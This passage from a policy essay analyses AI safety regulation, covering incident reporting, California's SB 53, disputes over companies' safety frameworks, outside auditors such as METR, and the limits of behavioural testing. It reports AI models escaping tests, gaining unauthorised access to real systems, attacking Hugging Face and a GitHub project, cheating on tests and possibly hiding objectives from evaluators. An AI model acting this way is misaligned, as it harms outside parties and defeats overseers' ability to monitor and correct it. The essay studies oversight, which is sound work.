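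Denmark provides unusually clear evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers and pilots to report incidents, but made the reports confidential and mostly shielded those who reported within 72 hours from punishment. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, said that its controllers filed 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. The number of incidents is very unlikely to have risen 65-fold, so controllers must have kept quiet about most of them under the old rules. The figures don't show how much the extra reports improved safety. No one can tell how many accidents the American system has prevented either, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

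AI regulators could copy some parts of the American system more easily than others. It mainly protects individuals, such as a pilot who admits to a mistake. The closest equivalent in AI would let an engineer tell a neutral body about a model's escape without fear of losing her job. Protecting whole companies would be riskier, because a company could avoid penalties for a bad safety system by reporting each failure. Reports would also be difficult to keep anonymous. Aviation has many thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that a rival could often guess which one had lost control of a model.

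A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. An agency could agree not to base a penalty on a prompt and complete report of an unintended incident. It could still act on other evidence and punish a company that hid an incident. The developer would still have to explain its conduct and could still face consequences, so it would remain accountable in Bovens's sense.

### Matching the report to the incident

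Aviation also requires reports of more serious events. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. These descriptions are much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a crew knows whether there was a fire. An AI law could similarly list events such as a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, or a developer finding that a model had disabled its monitoring. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

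Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, how quickly and fully a developer reports an incident depends on how serious it is. Only a small number of the worst incidents need an immediate response from police or other authorities. If a detailed report would distract the people dealing with an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and a full account once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. This answers much of Anthropic's 2024 complaint about SB 1047's 72-hour deadline.

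Less serious events could go into a periodic report, perhaps every three months, with similar ones grouped together. Periodic reports save time, and METR has argued that they also remove a reason to rush assessments just before a release. Under this system, OpenAI would have sent a short notice about the Hugging Face incident within days and a full report later. The posts on the German wiki might have gone into the next quarterly report, or been reported sooner if the law listed the takeover of someone else's website. Most attempts to cheat on tests would appear only as totals, but officials could ask why if the totals rose sharply.

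Legislators will probably still put some incidents in the wrong tier, because they can't foresee everything a new model might do. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have narrow authority to revise the list by adding surprising kinds of incident and dropping those that have become well understood.

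## Does enforcing companies' own promises make the promises weaker?

To help prevent failures, SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks, but it sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less, and critics fear that companies will do so.

### A strict promise and a vague one

Suppose the imaginary developer is choosing between a strict promise and a vague one. Under the strict promise, it would hold back any model that failed a named test until engineers had fixed the problem. Under the vague one, it would only "take appropriate measures". The strict promise would bring in an extra $10 million of business from cautious customers. But the next model has a 20% chance of failing the test, and waiting for a fix would cost $200 million in lost sales. If the company released a failed model anyway,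 the attorney general would have a 50% chance of finding out and winning a penalty.

If the company made the strict promise and kept it, it would gain $10 million and expect to lose $40 million (20% of $200 million), leaving it $30 million worse off on average than with the vague promise. If it planned to break the promise whenever a model failed, it would pay the penalty one time in ten. The table shows the average gain or loss compared with making the vague promise. The penalty includes business lost to bad publicity.

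| Choice | $1 million penalty | $150 million penalty | $500 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict promise, kept | −$30 million | −$30 million | −$30 million |
| Strict promise, broken if the model fails | +$9.9 million | −$5 million | −$40 million |
| Vague promise | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a $1 million penalty, the company does best by making the strict promise and breaking it. With the larger penalties, it does best by making the vague promise. No penalty is large enough to persuade this company to make the strict promise and keep it, because it can always avoid the penalty by promising less.

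A legal minimum would remove the option of making a vague promise. If every developer had to make the strict promise, this company would keep it only if the penalty exceeded $400 million, because only then would a 50% chance of paying it cost more, on average, than the $200 million delay. A minimum might also reduce the cost of delay, since rivals whose models failed would have to wait too. If the delay cost only $100 million, a penalty above $200 million would be enough.

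Under SB 53, the company could also make the strict promise, wait until a model failed, and rewrite the framework before releasing the model, as long as it published its reasons in time. If the bad publicity cost $20 million, this plan would leave the company $6 million better off on average than the vague promise, and with either of the larger penalties it would be the best choice. Enforcement might therefore do little to weaken the first version of a framework, because the company could drop the expensive parts when they started to matter.

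Actual fines are tiny compared with these companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A court could count several violations, and the publicity could hurt more than the fine, but the fine alone gives a company of that size little reason to change its wording.

Lawsuits under general law may worry companies more than SB 53 does. A claim that safety promises are deceptive, like the one the Associated Press reports in California's suit against OpenAI, can cover promises that no AI law requires. Since a specific promise is easier to prove false than a vague one, a company's lawyers would have reason to prefer vague promises even if SB 53 didn't exist.

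### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53's duties taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. The framework rates models by how dangerous they could be in several areas. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model rated "High" in any area without first putting safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), no earlier model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to count as High, but could not rule it out, so it added safeguards to stop people from using it for attacks.

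The Midas Project said that a High rating in cybersecurity also called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

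OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

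Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the clause was unambiguous. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted to departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release. Updating it would have been legal if OpenAI had published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

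If the state and a company disagree about what an unclear clause in the company's framework requires, a court could have trouble deciding who is right. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's good-faith exemption applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. In contract cases, judges often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, but when the state is seeking a penalty, they may be more inclined to favour the defendant's reading. If they accepted any plausible reading a company offered, vague drafting would become a defence, and companies would have good reason to draft more vaguely.

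No official outcome appears to be public. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In an October press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice says it is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law but does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

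Critics raised the missing safeguards again after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models reportedly worked on their own for days. "Where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. Those were later models, so the attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

The attack also raised questions about a more drastic promise in OpenAI's framework, to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston says a plain reading would put the models at that level. But he concedes the wording leaves room for dispute, since one test for Critical involves finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered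 the models Critical. The promise may still have had some effect, since The Next Web attributed the company's slowdown over Astra in August to critical cyber risk.

### Scores and revisions

Many frameworks were vague before any US state could penalise a company for breaking one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, evaluates and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. One was whether the company had defined how much risk it would accept. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it treated in an exemplary way. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

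Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best provisions any of the 12 had adopted would have scored 54%, so the criteria were demanding, but the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, and most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development.

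These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a long list of promises. The researchers also checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was any good, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

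Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final August 2025 version omitted them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, pointed to the weakening of commitments to pause in its 2026 index.

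xAI did keep one precise limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9% a week later and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns on broken promises, but anyone can compare 71.9% with 50%. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex turned on a capability that OpenAI itself could not measure reliably.

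Since 2023, Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which said that it would pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53's duties began, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that the older policy would remain voluntary and describe best practice, even where that went beyond what the law required.

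Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner than the older policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive, so the highest score in their study went to a document that Anthropic does not offer as its framework under SB 53. A court might still treat the older policy as a framework under the law, because it seems to fit the law's broad definition: documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

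In February 2026, Anthropic revised the voluntary policy and removed the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The revised policy sets out safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need, and relies more on publishing risk assessments that outsiders can review.

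### Law, competition or learning

Anthropic made both changes within three months of SB 53 taking effect, but the timing alone can't show that the law caused them. If fear of penalties were the main cause, we would expect companies to weaken the documents that the law enforces and leave their voluntary promises alone. The separate compliance framework fits that pattern well and is the best evidence so far that enforcing promises makes them weaker. But Anthropic did not withdraw an enforceable promise, because none of its promises had been enforceable under SB 53 before January. The law may also have led some companies to make commitments when they would otherwise have published nothing.

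The February revision doesn't fit the pattern well. Anthropic had already treated the policy as voluntary, so it had little reason to fear a fine under SB 53 for breaking it. Kaplan attributed the revision to competition, and other companies had loosened their promises before Newsom signed the law in September 2025. In April, OpenAI added the clause letting it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, and in August xAI dropped its thresholds. Both companies may have been anticipating new laws, since the EU's AI Act had already passed, but OpenAI's clause about rivals is a fairly direct sign of competitive pressure.

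Karnofsky's reason is closer to learning. He thought the old policy was flawed because the people judging whether a model was dangerous knew that a "yes" could stop the company's work. Any promise to pause carries this risk, whether or not a state enforces it, and a large fine would make it worse. A company that had learned from the flaw would presumably replace the promise with a better safeguard, such as having someone outside the company make the judgment, while one that was mainly worried about its rivals would be content to drop it. Anthropic's revision has elements of both responses.

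Researchers could help test whether SB 53 weakens companies' promises by scoring the frameworks again. SaferAI has kept its method fixed so that it can track changes, and some of the 12 companies, probably including Cohere, fall below the law's thresholds. The law would become a more likely explanation if scores fell only at the companies it covers, while competition would be more likely if they fell at all of them. But the covered companies also build the most capable models and face the fiercest competition, so even a clear difference between the groups would not prove that the law caused it. For now, competition explains the abandoned pause promises better than SB 53 does.

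### When self-written plans worked

By the 1990s, 14 US states required plants that used toxic chemicals to study their production, set goals and plan how to use or release less. The states generally let the plants choose their own goals and methods. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 plants inside and outside those states. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases by nearly 30% relative to the others, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded.

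Bennear could measure this without relying on the plans because federal law separately required plants to report their releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. But the plants reported their own figures, and only if they handled more than a certain amount of a chemical. Bennear later estimated that as much as 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might have come from plants dropping below the reporting threshold.

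The pollution laws also differed from SB 53 in what they enforced. Massachusetts, for example, required a certified planner to approve each plan but didn't require the plant to carry it out. A manager could therefore list an ambitious option without risking a penalty for not adopting it. Many plants adopted some of the options anyway, often because wasting fewer chemicals saved money, whereas a frontier developer that holds back a model usually loses sales. Bennear's result is good evidence that compulsory planning can change what companies do, but it doesn't show that companies will write demanding plans when a state can fine them for falling short.

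Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied promises more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so.

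Close inspection and explicit threats thus had different effects, although both are forms of enforcement. Short and Toffel explain the difference by arguing that threats can undermine a company's own willingness to obey the law, while regular surveillance supports it. They concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. Regulators did not assign inspections at random, so the closely watched facilities may have differed from the others in ways that don't appear in the data.

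California has neither of the conditions that helped most in these studies. Its emergency office has no inspection programme, and there is no public count of dangerous failures to compare with a company's plan. Regulators could create a rough equivalent of the toxic release figures by requiring every developer to count the same events, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment. These counts would be harder to interpret than pounds of a chemical, because a developer with better monitoring would detect more of them. Officials could also learn little from them about the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened. But the counts would let officials judge a company by something other than its own promises.

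A law could also separate honest analysis from binding promises. Developers would have to describe their models' dangers and consider every serious option for reducing them, but, as in Massachusetts, considering an option would not oblige them to adopt it. The large penalties would apply to breaches of a short list of minimum duties that the companies did not write. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would partly do this. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the federal official who sets those requirements would also define which changes to a framework count as material. That could make it harder for a company to present a weakened promise as a minor edit.

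Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details but doesn't want to leave them to the companies either. In US financial accounting, a private body of experts writes the rules and a federal agency oversees it. A similar body for AI would have less settled knowledge to draw on, because accountants have had far longer to agree on how to measure a profit than AI researchers have had to agree on how to measure a model's danger.

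Judging by the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave, a legal minimum would probably be easiest to write for governance. A company that copied all the best existing provisions would have scored 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive in charge of risk. A legislature could require companies to involve internal auditors and appoint such an executive without knowing how to test a model. On analysing and evaluating risk, even a company that copied all the best provisions would have scored only 39%, so a detailed legal standard might entrench weak methods.

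## Can outsiders check what developers say?

Internal auditors and a risk executive would still answer to the company's managers. A duty to explain achieves little unless someone outside the company can test its account. Otherwise, the imaginary developer could tell a regulator that its biological weapons tests were demanding, and the regulator would have no way to check.

Paid auditors, government evaluators, independent researchers and the company's own employees could all do some of this checking. The table compares what each usually contributes.

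| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditors | Internal documents, under terms the law or the company sets | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Good with records; fewer understand frontier models | They can publish or report a bad finding |
| Government evaluators | Whatever the law or a voluntary agreement gives them | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | High at a few national institutes, low at most state agencies | Potentially the most, if a statute grants it |
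| Independent researchers | Released models, and more by invitation | Varies with their funding and social ties | Often high | Publicity, and a company can withdraw an invitation |
| Employees | Everything their jobs touch | Low, because the company pays them | Highest | They can object, report or resign |

Employees know the most about what developers do but have the least power to act on it, while governments have more power and less information. Paid auditors are the easiest check to add by law, as Illinois has done with a requirement that starts in 2028, but they have a conflict of interest because the developers they audit pay them. The best evidence on how to reduce that conflict comes from factories in India.

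### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state pollution board. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The board considered the audits unreliable, and its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

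Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
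- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings well earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution in both groups.

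Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very clean results. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

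Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, a modest difference compared with the ordinary variation between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think plants cut pollution because they expected the board to receive more reliable reports, and the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

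The researchers could not tell which of the four changes had the most effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They had some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped separately. They argued that the parts depended on one another. For example, if officials repeat readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor business.

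### Five developers instead of 473 plants

Paying auditors from a common fund would carry over to AI most easily. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the states' regulatory costs, and a levy for audits could work the same way. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient if they hope to be rehired.

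Random assignment is harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. If there were five frontier developers and only four qualified evaluators, ties to a company's staff or investors might rule out two evaluators and leave two to draw from. A new evaluator also needs months to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, so drawing again every year would waste much of that work. A regulator could instead appoint an evaluator for three years, the longest Gujarat allowed, and have the sole power to dismiss it. The developer would then be unable to shop around for an evaluator, even though the choice was not very random.

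Repeat checks would also need some adjustment, because repeating one in five audits at five companies would mean one repeat a year, far too few to rank auditors by accuracy. The colleges in Gujarat repeated individual readings, and a second evaluator could likewise repeat a random fifth of the tests within every audit. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and the settings, because two honest evaluators who used different settings could disagree. Anthropic has warned that seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can change the results of a safety test, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

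Paying auditors for accuracy may not work at all for the most important judgments about AI, because nobody can measure the true probability that a model will cause a catastrophe in the way the colleges could measure sulphur dioxide again. A regulator could reward an auditor for accurate test scores and complete records, but auditors might then concentrate on those and neglect the harder questions.

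The experiment also relied on a board that punished polluters. Even honest audits would have given plants little reason to cut pollution if nobody acted on the results. The industry had earlier asked Gujarat's High Court to abolish the audits, arguing unsuccessfully that the board failed to follow up on them. If an AI audit only checks whether a company followed its own framework, the attorney general has nothing to punish when the framework is weak.

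### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluation group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has come closer than most outsiders to auditing a frontier developer. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material.

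In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. This difference matters because reassurance based on limited capability stops being valid as models improve.

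They were much more critical of the argument than of the conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone like the outside biologist, who could read only the public version, would have formed too favourable an impression.

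Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but when a company holds a veto, outsiders can't know whether it has ever blocked a less favorable review.

Some of METR's earlier work involved more questioning. For a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) received text missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the public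 report. This came close to accountability in Bovens's sense, except that Anthropic's participation was entirely voluntary.

On October 15 Anthropic announced better terms. It gave six METR staff work laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. So far only METR has these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the bottom one, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

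Redaction has already limited what the public can learn from greater access. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for an assessment published on November 5. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so for the most part nobody else knows how convincing it is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on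 redacted material, so readers know that evidence is missing but still have to trust METR about what it shows.

Critics doubt that METR deserves that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) repeats METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR also had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up if they had to read everything an Anthropic employee could.

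METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic does. Gyges's point about power still holds, though, because Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. A statute could give approved evaluators a right of entry and let only the regulator remove them, which would fix the problem without replacing METR.

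Even a weak outside check can make a company examine itself more closely. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that, while assembling records for METR in August, it found test transcripts that its own search had missed. The transcripts included a fourth incident in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real system.

### What tests of behaviour can prove

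Even an evaluator who works inside the company has to decide what counts as evidence. Most AI safety tests are behavioural, meaning that testers give a model tasks, or try to provoke it into misbehaving, and record what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests cannot support the most important assurances that laws now require, including that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control.

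Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because the model can demonstrate it, but cannot show that a model has no intention to deceive. If one model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it is tested, and another has no such objective, both produce the same test results, so an evaluator cannot use the results to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu call the difference between the access a law's evidence presumes and the access independent checkers have the "audit gap", and they put SB 53 in their worst category.

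Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine a model's internal workings. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe checking a million responses would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not mature enough to close the gap by themselves.

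A test can be useful without proving anything. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always pass the test, a pass leaves the chance at 5%. If it would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 2.6%. Passing more tests would lower it further, unless the model passes them all for the same reason, such as being able to recognise tests.

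A developer can also draw on other evidence. Besides its models' behaviour, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites limits on what they can do covertly, how the company trained them and how it monitors them. METR accepted the low rating largely because of the evidence that the models' covert abilities are limited. But evaluators learn about a model's limits mostly from behavioural tests too, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

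The paper also overstates the requirements of SB 53, which does not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. The law includes civil penalties, though smaller ones than SB 1047's, whereas Seth and Sankarapu suggest that it dropped them. Their ratings reflect the access that evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025, before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices.

Their argument still counts against any certificate that declares a model free of hidden objectives. A regulator could instead ask the developer how likely its tests were to catch a model that was hiding an objective, and what that estimate is based on.

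### Government evaluators and their deadlines

The UK's AI Security Institute shows what a skilled government evaluator can find. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack a real software project. The institute investigated and found that the model often acknowledged that its actions could harm a real person but went ahead anyway, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). The institute and Anthropic published their findings in October. Government evaluators can also create risks, since the attack began in the institute's test.

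No state agency has comparable expertise yet. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the guide to implementing SB 53, explains that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for certainty may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems, because the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify what they say. Singer and colleagues advise California to strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies, decide how officials should sort incident reports by importance, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

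This advice is sensible, but it makes SB 53's verification provisions sound stronger than they are. The emergency office has no express power to demand test results, so more staff would help it read companies' reports but not check them.

Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at California's emergency office. His co-writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. According to the report, they did the work before moving. The moves are no reason to dismiss its advice, and Chen's benefits the state, but they show how few people have this expertise and how readily companies can hire them.

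An agency needs enough people to notice when a summary is vague, choose which results to examine, and judge whether an auditor did the work. It can do this without matching the companies' research staff, but it needs many more people if it has to test every model before release, especially with a deadline.

Suppose an agency has two teams, and each takes 20 working days to evaluate a model carefully. That is the minimum the EU Code recommends allowing for outside testing. In a year of 250 working days, the teams can evaluate 25 models. If five developers each submit eight models, the agency receives 40, which is 15 more than it can evaluate. If developers may release a model once the deadline passes, as OpenAI proposed in June, those 15 are released without an evaluation. If they have to wait, the backlog grows by 15 models a year, and politicians will probably press the agency to hurry.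 The agency could also meet every deadline by spending only 12.5 days on each model. This last outcome is the hardest for the public to notice, because every model would have an official evaluation.

Drug regulation provides some evidence that deadlines affect the quality of regulators' decisions. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for deciding on new drugs, in return for fees from drug companies. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. Agency staff disputed their data. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since faster approval also gets good drugs to people sooner.

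Several rules could reduce the damage. The time allowed for evaluation could start only when the evaluator has the model and all the documents it asked for, so that a slow developer would delay only itself. Fees could rise with the number of models submitted. The law could also block or delay a release when evaluators conclude "we could not tell", which is roughly what Astra's testers concluded. METR (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over checks on a single model at release, which would spread the work over the year and cover models that a company uses only internally.

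### Employees

Staff can see what a visiting evaluator might take weeks to find. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He resigned in the autumn of 2026, and Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his statement that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson thinks that specific rules matter less than a company's culture. His resignation also shows that the person who writes a reassuring document may have doubts that its readers never hear. Employees can be wrong or have incomplete information, and many own shares that would fall in value if a release were delayed.

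SB 53's main whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and New York's act has no whistleblower protection. Contractors and the METR staff at Anthropic probably fall outside SB 53 because they are not the developer's employees. If Anthropic ended METR's access because of an unwelcome finding, the whistleblower rules would probably not help.

Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, which could be one of the most useful parts of the arrangement. But SB 53 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who tells METR something embarrassing is relying on Anthropic's goodwill, and an employee of a company without such a policy would be taking a bigger risk. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by adding approved evaluators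 to the list and extending protection to anyone who works on a model, including contractors.

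## Who should be covered, and how detailed should the rules be?

Audits and whistleblower protection help only at companies that the law covers. Legislators want to cover every developer whose models could cause a catastrophe and exempt everyone else. Nobody can measure a model's danger reliably enough to write it into a statute, so legislators use proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, the company's revenue or its research spending.

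### Three developers

Consider how the current tests would treat three invented companies.

- The giant trained its latest model with 10^27 operations, earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI research.
- The start-up trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It spends $2 billion a year of its investors' money on research but has earned only $30 million since it opened.
- The distiller has 40 employees and sells small models. It trains them by distillation, which means using a larger model's outputs as training material. Its best model took 3 × 10^24 operations, and it earns $15 million a year.

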